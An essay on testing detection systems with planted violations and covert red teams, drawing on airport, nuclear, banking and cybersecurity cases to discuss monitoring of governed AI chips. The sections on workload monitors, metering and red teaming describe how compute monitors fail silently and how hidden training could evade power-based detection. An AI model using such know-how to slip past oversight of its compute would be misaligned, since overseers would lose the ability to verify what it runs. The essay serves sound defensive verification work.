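# Testing Enforcement with Planted Violations and Covert Red Teams, from Airports to AI Chips

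## Why a detection system has to be tested with staged breaches

A planted violation is a rule breach that an authorised tester stages to see whether it is detected. The practice is common where missing a real breach would have serious consequences. Aviation authorities send testers through airport checkpoints with imitation weapons in their luggage, and in some rounds of testing the screeners have missed most of the weapons. Quality managers slip samples of known content into laboratories' daily work, and banks run invented transactions through their money-laundering detection software. Mock attackers test the defences of nuclear sites. A newer possible use is to test the monitoring of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. The US Congress and the chip designer NVIDIA are moving towards remote checks on where these chips are, and researchers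 are working on ways to tell from outside what the chips are doing.

A detection system can go a long time without raising an alarm. The people it watches may be following the rules, or the system may have stopped working. The record looks the same either way, because a detector can have a silent failure, a fault that makes it miss violations without any outward sign. Such a fault can last longer than one that causes false alarms, since someone will soon repair a smoke alarm that sounds all night.

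### What a year without alarms shows

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that its detector is dead, meaning that it would miss every violation. The operator, who runs the monitored equipment and might have reason to cheat, has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year. The detection rate of a working detector, meaning the share of planted or real violations it detects, is 95%.

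A year passes in silence. A dead detector is certain to be silent. A working one is silent in the 95% of years without cheating, and also in the 0.25% of years in which the operator cheats and gets away with it, which makes 95.25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

chance that the detector is dead, after a silent year = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.9525) ≈ 10.4%.

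The regulator began the year thinking there was a 10% chance that the detector didn't work, and a year without alarms has taught it almost nothing. Silence is even less informative when cheating is rarer, because a working detector has less to react to. If the chance of cheating is 1% a year, the regulator's estimate after a silent year is 10.1%.

Now let the regulator stage one violation, again starting from 10%. A dead detector will miss it for certain and a working one will miss it one time in twenty. If the planted violation goes unnoticed, the chance that the detector is dead becomes

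0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

With these numbers, it would take about 62 consecutive years without an alarm to raise the same degree of suspicion. An alarm during the test shows that the detector has not failed completely, provided the planted violation caused the alarm.

A completely dead detector is the easiest fault to find. Suppose instead that the possible fault leaves the detector catching 30% of violations. It will then pass a single test three times in ten, and a pass brings the chance of a fault down only to

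(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%.

A third of the original doubt remains. Test coverage is the chance that one planted violation exposes a given fault. It is 100% for a detector that catches nothing and 70% for one that still catches 30% of violations. Coverage is lower still for milder faults, so a testing programme has to decide how many violations to plant.

The calculation makes two simplifications. It treats whether the detector works and whether the operator cheats as unrelated, although an operator who discovers that the detector is dead has more reason to cheat. It also leaves out false alarms, which are alarms set off by permitted activity. If a working detector produces one false alarm a year on average, then a year without any alarms raises the chance that the detector is dead to about 24%. A false alarm is only weak evidence that the detector can do its job,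 because it shows that something can still trigger the system but not that a violation would.

A good detector raises few false alarms, so a lack of alarms doesn't reveal that a detector is broken. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor for one AI processor that raised a single alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A badly calibrated version raised none. Nobody could have identified the broken monitor from these two alarm records. A positive control revealed the difference. This is a sample or event that the tester knows to be a violation and uses to check that the detector responds to violations. The working monitor flagged all the prohibited work hidden among the permitted work, while the badly calibrated one flagged 0.17% of it.

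### The detection chain, and who knows about the test

So far "the detector" has meant a single device, but in most enforcement systems the device is only the first step in a detection chain. A sensor picks up a signal, an alarm goes off, a person judges whether it matters, someone investigates, and an authority imposes a sanction. A violation ends in a sanction only if every step works, so the steps' success rates multiply. If each of the five works nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 59% of violations end in a sanction.

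The later links are easy to neglect because they are dull. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that sets standards for secure hardware, says that when chips report on their own software, the reports do nothing for security if the system receiving them merely logs them where nobody looks. A violation in such a system would have no consequence even if every sensor passed every technical check.

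How much of the detection chain a test covers depends largely on who knows about it. In a declared test, the people being tested know it is happening. For example, an inspector might tell a monitoring centre that a prohibited job will start on a certain machine at noon, then watch for the alarm. Declared tests are cheap, safe and easy to repeat, and they are often enough to check a sensor. But they reveal little about how an analyst responds on an ordinary night, when forty alerts come in and most are closed unread, because the analyst is expecting the alert at noon.

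A covert test is one that the people operating the detection system don't know is taking place. It tests their judgement under normal conditions, and whatever follows from it, until a test controller stops the test. Test controllers are the few people who know about the test and have the power to stop it. Without them, a staged breach could end in a real arrest or shutdown. A test, covert or not, may also involve a red team, an authorised group that plays the adversary and chooses its own methods within agreed limits. The simplest planted violations need only a tester following a script.

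### Stings and vulnerability research

Two other activities resemble planted violations closely enough that people use the same words for all of them.

In a sting, an investigator gives a suspect the opportunity to break a rule and waits to see what the suspect does. For example, an undercover officer might ask a dealer to ship restricted servers to a forbidden country. The dealer's decision is evidence about the dealer. If the dealer refuses, the officer learns nothing about whether customs would have noticed the shipment. In a planted violation, the tester commits the breach, with permission. If the detection system misses it, that shows a weakness in the system but is not evidence that the operator has cheated. Legally, stings raise the problem of entrapment, while planted violations raise questions about authority and safety.

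The other is vulnerability research, the search for flaws in a design. Researchers take a device apart in a laboratory, usually with no time limit, and look for any way to defeat it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes how a series of published attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, broke SGX, a feature of Intel processors meant to shield a program from the rest of the computer. A finding of that kind may apply to every unit of the design, but a regulator cannot learn from it whether the staff at a particular site would notice somebody using the attack, or whether the monitor installed there is switched on. Planted violations test both, but a system can catch every breach that testers stage and still contain a flaw that none of them thought of.

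For AI chips, most calls for testing so far have been for vulnerability research. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways states could check one another's large-scale use of AI chips. Three are technical, using security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and physical sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially, and they ask for red teams to attack the proposals as they mature. Vulnerability research has to come early, because covert tests of a device are of little use if its design is easy to defeat, but it is no longer enough once regulators rely on the device.

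### Governed AI chips in December 2026

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with built-in or attached mechanisms that let an outside party check the chip's location, use or software. These processors are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units). The outside party could be an export-control agency, the manufacturer, a customer who rents the machine or, under some future treaty, a rival state.

Smuggling is the immediate reason for interest in testing chip enforcement. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Real violations occur, then, so when a monitor detects nothing, we cannot assume that the operators are honest. The main legislative response, the Chip Security Act, is still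 a bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes it as one of three chip-security measures under consideration for the annual defence bill, and says the methods it would accept include inspections and location signals. According to Rehman's reading in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose the method and give it up to a year after enactment to impose that method on exported chips.

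Four mechanisms recur in these discussions, and they are at very different stages.

Attestation is the most mature. A chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. The chip takes a fingerprint of its software, signs it with the key and sends the result to a verifier, which compares it with approved values. Cloud customers already rely on this when they put confidential data on somebody else's computers. NVIDIA sells no separate product for regulators, but its Fleet Intelligence service, which monitors GPUs in data centres, includes attestation. A program on the host computer collects the signed measurements, and NVIDIA's own servers return a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The feature works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older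 Hopper chips.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, stresses that attestation can establish that a certain piece of code is running unaltered, but that somebody still has to examine the code to learn what it will do. General-purpose software that passes attestation can be used to train either a permitted model or a forbidden one.

Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply comes back within 20 milliseconds is at most 3,000 kilometres from the server, or nearer 2,000 if the message went by optical fibre. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as it really comes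 from that chip. Ansari relays an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost below a million dollars over several years.

A year ago, NVIDIA's location verification software was only a demonstration. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) described it as unreleased and optional for customers. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. This would let them verify the identity and location of their hardware for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and it estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires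 Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The company being monitored installs the software and sees the results on its own dashboard, so it may also be among the first to see signs of a breach. A correct location does not rule out every breach. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) summarises new Commerce Department rules aimed at restricted users who reach chips remotely through data centres in third countries, in which case the chips never move.

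A workload monitor uses power draw or other signals to detect what kind of work a chip is doing, especially whether the work is training (building or improving a model) or inference (running a finished one). A regulator or treaty partner would use it to check an operator's declaration without having to trust the operator. Ansari rates the technique as ready for use where cloud companies cooperate and as needing more engineering where operators try to hide their work. Monitors meant for hostile conditions are still research projects. Kimpson's ran on one GPU, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested another on the simulated power draw of a whole facility.

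Finally, metering means recording how much computation a chip performs. It is attractive because some rules already depend on that quantity. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but authorities rely on developers' own figures, as Ansari points out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would report a total that governments and outside auditors could verify without seeing the developer's data or code.

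No such meter exists that a suspicious outsider could trust. NVIDIA's H100 has counters for operations and memory traffic, but its designers meant them for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that developing a trustworthy one would take 18 months to four years, and deploying it widely another four years. Reading the electricity meter is a poor substitute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that if inspectors had only a power record, hidden work on one common GPU could, in the worst case, reach 116% of the machine's declared capacity without being detected. The figure exceeds 100% because the hidden work can use a faster number format.

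## Choosing what to simulate and how hard to make it

Before staging a violation, a tester has to choose which part of the detection chain to test and how skilled a cheater to imitate. Both choices affect what the result means. Border officers who miss a radioactive source in an open box have a worse problem than officers who miss one that an expert has shielded with lead. But if they find the source in the open box, the test shows little about how they would do against the expert.

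A test can start at any link in the chain. To check only the analysts, a tester can put a made-up alarm in their queue. A covert breach tests the sensor and the people behind it together, so if nobody responds, the testers can't tell from that alone which link failed. One way to find out is to repeat the breach as a declared test. If the sensor detects the declared breach, the fault probably lies with the people or procedures behind it.

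A cheat's ability depends on skill, money, time and inside knowledge. With AI chips, the cheat could be an employee who runs an unapproved job over a weekend, a trader with a shell company, or a government with its own chip engineers. A test that imitates the employee provides little evidence about whether enforcement would catch the government.

Tests come in roughly four levels of difficulty. The easiest uses a standard harmless marker that every detector ought to recognise. A scripted breach is harder because the tester actually breaks the rules, though by following fixed instructions. A realistic breach copies the methods of actual offenders, which the tester learns from intelligence reports and past cases. The hardest test uses a free-play red team, which finds its own way in and changes its plan as it goes.

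### Markers and scripted breaches

The best-known marker is the EICAR file, a harmless string of 68 characters that antivirus companies have agreed to treat as a virus. Anyone can save it on a computer and see whether the antivirus software flags it. If the software doesn't, it is probably switched off, badly configured or not scanning that folder, and somebody should fix it the same day. A pass shows only that the software is running and its alerts work, since a program that recognised nothing but the EICAR file would also pass. An easy control can mislead in the same way for a workload monitor on AI chips.

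US Customs and Border Protection runs tests that come close to scripted breaches. Its testers secretly try to take radioactive material through seaports, airports, land crossings and road checkpoints. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2014) counted 144 of these covert operations between fiscal years 2006 and 2013, at 86 of the 655 locations where Customs and Border Protection could have tested.

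These tests cover several stages of detection. At seaports and land crossings, vehicles and containers drive through large radiation monitors. When a monitor sounds, an officer uses a handheld device to identify the material, and for some sources the officer must also call the agency's scientists. Airport officers and checkpoint agents generally rely on wearable, pager-sized detectors. The test counts as a success only if the officer both detects the material and stops it, following the agency's written procedure.

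Officials told GAO that they keep covert tests within what the equipment can do and away from known weaknesses. They explore the equipment's limits in declared tests. Restricting covert tests this way is reasonable for testing staff, because nobody can excuse a miss by saying the material was undetectable. But it makes a pass much less reassuring, because a competent smuggler would start with the known weaknesses.

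The government removed the success rates from the public version of the audit but left in the problems that recurred in the agency's own summaries of its tests at ports of entry. Officers did not follow procedures, equipment did not always work as designed, and officers made mistakes because they lacked training. Finding these problems did not take a clever opponent, which is the best argument for running simple tests before difficult ones.

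GAO was more critical of the choice of what to smuggle and where. Most of the tests used ordinary radioactive sources, and only one or two a year used a stand-in for the uranium or plutonium that could go into a nuclear bomb. Road checkpoints, which generally lie 25 to 100 miles inside the border, made up about 5% of the possible locations but received 45 of the 144 tests. The testers picked sites based on size, traffic, managers' requests and the results of earlier tests. Nobody had assessed which materials and places carried the most risk, a step that also matters in choosing scenarios for airports. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to make that assessment.

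### How access changes the difficulty

Whether an inspector notices a given breach can depend on what the host lets them see. An American experiment measured this with real nuclear weapons.

In the 1960s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union each destroy some of their weapons and hand the nuclear material over for peaceful use. Foreign inspectors would have to confirm that the weapons were genuine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* briefly describes a joint programme that the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had begun in 1963 to test such ideas. The programme's last and largest trial was Field Test 34, in the summer and autumn of 1967. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Project CLOUD GAP* (1967), an internal memorandum, records that the commission's staff had expected such a test to be of doubtful value.

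*Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report, describes the design. Twenty-six inspectors, nearly all serving military officers, trained for ten days and then followed four batches of weapons through four government plants. The batches contained 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. Working in teams of two or four, the inspectors had to call each weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake.

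The designers gave three of the four types of fake a flaw that would show only at a certain level of access. A practice bomb had plutonium in the wrong place, which a Geiger counter ought to reveal. An artillery shell contained uranium that should have looked wrong on a gamma spectrometer, an instrument that identifies radioactive materials from their radiation. A training bomb would pass as real until inspectors saw an X-ray of it. The designers thought the fourth type, a dummy nuclear warhead in a Hawk anti-aircraft missile, was good enough to fool inspectors at every level. They could therefore predict what share of the fakes a competent team would spot.

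| What the inspectors could do | Fakes they should have spotted | Fakes they spotted | Real weapons they called fake | Classified facts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 0% | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 25% | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 50% | 53% | 8% | 60 |
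| Also study X-rays | 75% | 62% | 5% | 112 |

Overall, the teams made 478 correct calls out of 720, or 66%, but this total combines results from different levels of access. With the lowest access, they called 15% of the real weapons fake and only 3% of the fakes. They were guessing, and the few fakes they caught are no evidence of skill. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The misses at this level do not count against the inspectors either, because the designers had made sure that there was nothing to see. With X-rays, however, evidence was available for three-quarters of the fakes, and the teams still missed some of it.

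Better inspectors would not have solved the problem. After the field test, five teams from the commission's laboratories judged the same weapons on paper. They spotted 8% of the fakes from outside information and 58% with X-rays, no better than the officers had done at the highest level of access. They got every weapon right only when they had complete information about the dismantling. But each increase in access gave away more secrets, as the last column shows. Owners of AI chips have a similar worry that inspections could expose their code and data.

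A second part of the trial tested laboratory work. Inspectors watched or carried out analyses of uranium and plutonium in the host's laboratories, and the host's technicians cheated in 187 of 504 operations. In one trick, they made uranium seem about 2% richer in its weapons-usable form than it was. The inspectors caught seven of the 187 attempts, or about 4%, but at least four of those were exposed by mishaps on the cheats' side. A rigged instrument malfunctioned and revealed three attempts, and a technician who didn't understand the ruse gave away another by talking in front of the inspectors. The inspectors' own skill can therefore account for at most three detections, or 1.6% of the attempts. The other four still have some value as evidence, because real cheats also blunder, but they show more about how careless the cheats were than about how well the inspection worked. In a final round,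 three professional scientists faced 12 evasions and noticed none.

Both parts were declared tests in that the inspectors knew they were taking part in an exercise, though not which weapons or samples were false. The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses the same arrangement in its integrated field exercises. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site of a suspected explosion, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that it is not on track to enter into force, so exercises are the only practice available. The organisation held one in Kazakhstan in 2008 and a larger one in Jordan in 2014, and it chose Sri Lanka to host a third, scheduled for 2025. In Jordan, inspectors spent about five weeks searching nearly 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea for signs of an invented explosion in an invented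 country, without knowing what the scenario's writers had given them to find.

An exercise like this can show whether a team can organise a search and recognise the signs its planners supplied. It is weaker evidence of how the team would do with a real test, whose traces might be fainter or of a kind the planners couldn't safely imitate.

### Breaches copied from real offenders

Testers may script a breach that no real cheat would attempt. They can avoid this by first studying real offenders. Kutz (2009), in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, told Congress how GAO investigators had tried to buy sensitive equipment and smuggle it abroad. The investigators asked government agencies what terrorists and foreign governments were trying to obtain, and read the public records of export prosecutions. Then they incorporated a fictitious company with a website and rented mailboxes, and tried to buy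 the equipment under false names.

Undercover investigators tried to obtain 12 kinds of item. They bought ten, including a guidance chip for $3,146 and a used engine computer for an F-16 fighter for $570. They borrowed another, a pair of encrypted military radios, from a distributor who also offered one of them a job. For the last, an electronic instrument costing over $7,500, they only confirmed that the seller would have sold it. Seven of the items had already been central to criminal cases. One was an accelerometer, and a man had received a 12-month sentence for conspiring to export the same type to China.

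The investigators then obtained non-working copies of some items from the manufacturers and mailed them, with false paperwork, to a country that smugglers used as a staging point. The parcels left the United States without inspection. Foreign police, who knew about the test, checked that the seals were intact and sent the parcels back.

Selling these items inside the United States was legal, and the law did not require sellers to check who was buying. A successful purchase was therefore mostly evidence of a gap in the rules, because there was no official detection system to get past. Some sellers had their own checks, and the purchases were a fair test of those. A dealer in the infrared flags that soldiers wear claimed to ask every customer for military identification but did not ask for it. A seller of body armour accepted a forged identity. The seller of the engine computer checked the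 invented buyer against public records and found nothing suspicious.

The parcels were also a fair test, because exporting the real items without permission would have been illegal and customs officers had the power to open the boxes. According to Kutz, the officials responsible were not surprised by the result, because they thought it was impossible to search everything that leaves the country. They already knew about the weakness, but the test also informed Congress. Kutz concluded that the best place to stop illegal exports was the point of sale, because an item was unlikely to be found after that.

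When a test breach modelled on a real case succeeds, it shows that a route offenders have used is still open, so the testers don't have to speculate about what a cheat might do. It helps if they record in advance which link should stop the breach, and under which rule, so that nobody blames an inspector for a gap in the law. When the system catches the breach, it has stopped a method offenders used in the past, but they may have changed methods since, particularly if the prosecution that inspired the test was widely reported.

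### Red teams with free play

Free-playing red teams are well established in computer security, and some jurisdictions legally require large banks to face them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published unusually frank accounts of two mock intrusions. These are useful to other fields mainly because they describe what the defenders noticed and when.

The target of the first, in 2023, was a large civilian agency of the federal government. Its security staff had no warning, although a few insiders knew and could act as test controllers. The red team behaved like the hackers of a hostile state and took control of most of the agency's network. The defenders had several chances to notice:

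- Security software detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first one it sent by email. Staff did not always read the alerts.
- A fault in one of the team's own programs caused 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in a single afternoon. The monitoring tools did not mark it as unusual.
- System administrators saw odd behaviour and looked into it for weeks. The central security team never heard about their investigation.

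After five months, the red team told the security team about the test. Until then the agency had never asked whether something it had seen was part of a test, and it did not appear to be investigating. The red team spent the next three months working out with the staff how they could have noticed.

The sensors had partly worked, but the person who should have read the alarm didn't, and communication between two groups of employees also broke down. A test with a harmless marker could easily have missed these failures, because the security software might have raised its alert on time and the tester might have concluded that the system worked.

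CISA also made the test easier for the defenders as it went on. After the team reached its first objectives, it used a wider and often cruder range of tools to see what would attract attention. This addresses a common complaint that expert red teams beat everybody and so reveal nothing about ordinary attackers. Defenders who miss an expert may only be outclassed, but the expert's skill no longer explains the failure if they keep missing the intruder as the methods become cruder.

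CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published later in 2024, describes a test of about three months at a critical infrastructure organisation that had requested it. The team got in through a tool left on a server after an earlier security test. It thought this weakness was too dangerous to leave in place and reported it straight away. The defenders then found much of the team's activity on one part of the network, and they declared an incident a week after they began to fix the problem. Over several weeks they reduced the team's access there to four machines. The test controllers then asked them to watch and report instead of blocking. On another part of the network, the defenders left much of the intrusion unchallenged.

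This is a better result than the federal agency's, but the defenders had received a tip. It shows how well they could respond once they knew where to look, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have looked without the tip. They had found and reported the same weakness before the test, but the organisation's leaders had given it low priority, which better sensors would not have fixed.

A miss against a red team proves that people with that much skill and time have at least one way through, but it doesn't show how often a less capable cheat would succeed. Catching the team is stronger evidence than any scripted test can give, but it is only one result, and a different team might have tried something else.

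Testers should keep separate scores for each level of difficulty, because a combined score depends on the mix of tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system catches 90% of scripted breaches and 10% of red-team attacks. If testers stage 80 scripted breaches and 20 red-team attacks in a year, the combined detection rate is 74%. If they stage 50 of each the next year, the rate drops to 50%, even though the system is no worse. An agency could therefore raise its combined rate just by planting easier violations.

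### Can testers get beyond their own imagination?

The main objection to planted violations is that testers simulate only what they can imagine. Enforcement gets better at catching those breaches and test scores improve, but someone who cheats in a way the testers didn't think of can still go undetected.

The defenders at the federal agency had practised against in-house red teams with particular habits. CISA found that they had grown used to catching those teams' methods, and that an intruder with different ones avoided nearly all of their detection.

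Nuclear inspections have had the same problem on a larger scale. Baker describes how early inspections for nuclear weapons programs concentrated on the facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Even if a tester had diverted material from declared facilities every month and inspectors had caught every attempt, the tests would not have revealed that inspectors were missing the secret facilities.

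Red teams and past cases widen the range of what testers try, up to a point. An outside team showed the federal agency what its in-house teams had not. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system, and inspectors now look for undeclared sites as well. In a more modest example, the organisers of Field Test 34 asked laboratory specialists afterwards how else a host could cheat. The specialists thought they could exaggerate the uranium content by about 5%, compared with 2% in the test. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency described the evasions it had tried as relatively unsophisticated.

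But records of past cases include only the offenders who were discovered, so a test built from export prosecutions will lean towards methods that have failed at least once. Red teams have a different weakness, because they work to a deadline and within legal and safety limits that a real cheat would ignore, and their members have often learned the trade in the same places as the defenders.

Changing who plays the adversary helps with the second problem. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that teams from the US intelligence agencies test the security of the infrastructure on which companies develop and run AI, and that private security companies try to corrupt the models. Intelligence officers know how states break into systems, and they are less likely than a chip company's engineers to share the company's assumptions about what an attacker would bother to do. A regulator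 of AI chips could also give one team the design documents and another team no information, then compare what they try.

None of this shows how many methods of cheating no one has thought of, and neither does a long run of passes. That limitation matters much less when a monitor misses a planted violation. The monitor has failed, however unimaginative the tester was, and the regulator can act on that result without knowing what the cleverest cheat would do.

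## Authorising a test and running it without harm

A tester who carries an imitation bomb into an airport does the same thing as a terrorist on a trial run, except that someone with the authority to permit the test has approved it beforehand. Whoever approves it also has to decide who else will know, who can stop the test and who will clean up afterwards.

European aviation law restricts who may run a test and for what purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 18 2010* (2010) defines a test as a trial in which a country's aviation security authority "simulates intent to commit an act of unlawful interference" to examine how well existing security measures work. Under this definition, a journalist who smuggles a knife past the screeners for a story has not carried out a test, even if the result is useful. The regulation also obliges governments to give the authority the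 powers it needs to monitor and enforce the rules.

The EU's rules for banks cover at length how to keep a covert test from doing damage while customers are using the systems being tested.

### Covert attacks on European banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU law on the reliability of financial firms' computer systems. It requires the most important firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team uses real attackers' methods to try to break into the firm's live systems. These firms must test at least once every three years, though the supervisor can ask a firm to test more or less often, according to Springlex's online copy of the relevant article, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which took effect in July 2025, sets out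 the detailed rules.

The rules apply to banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, to clearing houses and securities depositories, and to the largest trading venues and insurers. They also apply to payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm on this list if the test isn't justified, or add another firm. The Commission limited the list because these tests can crash live systems and destroy or expose data.

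Five groups take part.

| Group | Who they are | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | At least two test managers at the public body in charge of testing | Order the test, approve its main documents and follow every stage |
| Test controllers | A few senior employees of the firm | Hire the testers, manage the risks and suspend the test if necessary |
| Intelligence provider | An outside company | Works out who might attack the firm and how |
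| Red team | Outside specialists or, with permission, the firm's own | Carries out the attack |
| Defenders | The firm's security staff and those of its suppliers | Do their normal work, unaware of the test |

A test begins when the authority notifies the firm. Within three months the firm sends the authority a plan, the name of the lead controller and a code name for the test. Within six months it proposes which of its activities the red team should attack, and its board must approve the proposal. The intelligence provider then spends about four weeks studying the firm and its likely attackers. The lead controller picks at least three scenarios from the provider's suggestions, and only one of them may rest on an imagined future threat. The red team turns these into a plan that lists the techniques it may and may not use, and the authority and the controllers both approve it.

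Only the controllers, the board, the red team, the intelligence provider and the authority may know about the test, so that the security staff are no more alert than usual.

The covert phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the red team reports every week to the controllers and the test managers. If the red team gets stuck, the controllers can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, to let it try the later stages of the attack. The red team has to list any leg-ups in its report, because they change what the result means. If the controllers let the team into the network and it then reaches the payment system, the firm learns that its inner defences are weak, but not whether an attacker could have got that far unaided.

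The firm has to make sure the controllers hear about anything the defenders detect. The controllers keep the response from escalating where necessary, then propose a way to continue the test in secret, which the test managers have to approve. The lead controller can suspend the test if it threatens data, property or important services. The controllers also have to plan for harm that the defenders might do, because an employee who believes a criminal is inside the network might reasonably disconnect a system that thousands of customers need.

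If the exercise can't continue any other way, the authority can let the red team and the defenders finish it together. The time they spend working together counts towards the 12 weeks. The firm has to disclose it in its summary report, but the authority's final certificate need only give the length of the whole phase, so someone who sees only the certificate can't tell how many of those weeks were covert.

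Clean-up is part of the testers' job. They remove their malicious software and any back doors, shut down the channels through which they controlled it, delete the passwords they stole and tell the firm which accounts they broke into. They also set their tools to stop working after a certain date or outside the agreed systems. In one of the American intrusions described earlier, the red team got in through a tool left over from a previous security test.

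When the covert phase ends, the lead controller tells the defenders what has happened. The red team has four weeks to write its report. The defenders then write their own, going through the attack step by step and listing what they detected, with the matching log entries. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay it together and try variations the red team had no chance to attempt. The firm later submits a plan for repairs. To make it easier for firms to be open, the Commission urges authorities not to let test managers supervise the same firm during the test.

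Six months to settle the scope, four weeks of intelligence work, 12 weeks of attack and ten weeks of review add up to a year, not counting the time the authority takes to give its approvals. A firm that tests every three years could therefore be undergoing a test a third of the time.

The firm also has a lot of influence over its own test. It proposes the targets, chooses the controllers and hires the red team, although at least one test in three has to use outside testers. The authority's approvals are the main protection against a test that is too easy. This arrangement makes sense when the firm and its supervisor both want to keep thieves out. It would work less well for AI chips if the regulator suspected the operator, because the operator's managers could not be trusted to keep a test secret from the people who might be cheating. The regulator would have to put its own staff or an independent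 body in charge, and they would know less about what an intervention might break.

### Announced attacks on American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announces its mock attacks on nuclear power plants in advance, because armed guards who weren't warned might shoot the attackers. These attacks, which the NRC calls force-on-force exercises, are therefore declared tests, although the guards aren't supposed to know the attackers' plan.

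The U.S. Code (2014) requires the NRC to evaluate the security of the plants it selects at least once every three years, using force-on-force exercises that simulate the threat plants must be able to withstand. It also requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results. No such law existed when the programme began in 1991, and plants took part voluntarily, about once every eight years.

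A 2026 background paper by the NRC staff describes the current procedure. Inspectors spend a week at the plant studying its defences and rehearsing possible attacks on a tabletop. They write scenarios for a trained mock attack force, which plans and rehearses its mission over the next two weeks. During those weeks the plant can object that part of a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the threat plants must defend against. The attackers then try to reach and pretend to destroy a set of equipment whose loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

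To avoid injuries, participants in a mock attack on a plant fire blanks, and laser transmitters on their weapons register hits on sensors that the other side wears. One guard force fights the mock attackers while a second stays out of the exercise and protects the site. Staff walk the route before each attack to look for hazards, and a controller watches each participant during it.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025. Inspectors held 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel facility. In 30 of them the defence was effective. In one, the attackers simulated destroying part of the target equipment before the guards stopped them. In the other two, the defence was ineffective. Three more exercises were cancelled because of bad weather and a government shutdown.

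These guards had known for weeks that an attack was coming, so their 91% success rate is closer to a best case than to their usual performance. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) gives some idea of the difference. It reviewed 80 reports on exercises from 1991 to 2001, when plants received up to 12 months' notice. In at least 45 cases, the plant used the notice to add guards, barriers or defensive positions, or to train its guards further. The attackers won at least one mock battle in 10 of those 45 cases (22%), compared with 19 of the 35 (54%) in which the plant relied on the security in its official plan.

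The plants chose whether to prepare, so part of the gap may come from better management at the ones that did. But an NRC official told GAO that the reports left out many of the extra guards. He said that in 52 of the first 55 exercises, plants used more guards than the plan required, by an average of 80%. If he was right, many of the 35 supposedly unprepared plants had extra guards too, and the figures probably understate the effect of preparation.

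A plant could send the extra guards home once the inspectors had left, and the NRC had no power to object because those guards weren't in the security plan. In November 2000 the NRC stopped plants from adding guards or barriers for an exercise. The Department of Energy, which tests its own nuclear sites, instead let a site strengthen its defences beforehand. Whatever the site added became a permanent part of its plan, and inspectors came back to check. Under that rule, advance notice still makes the test less realistic, but it leaves the site better protected.

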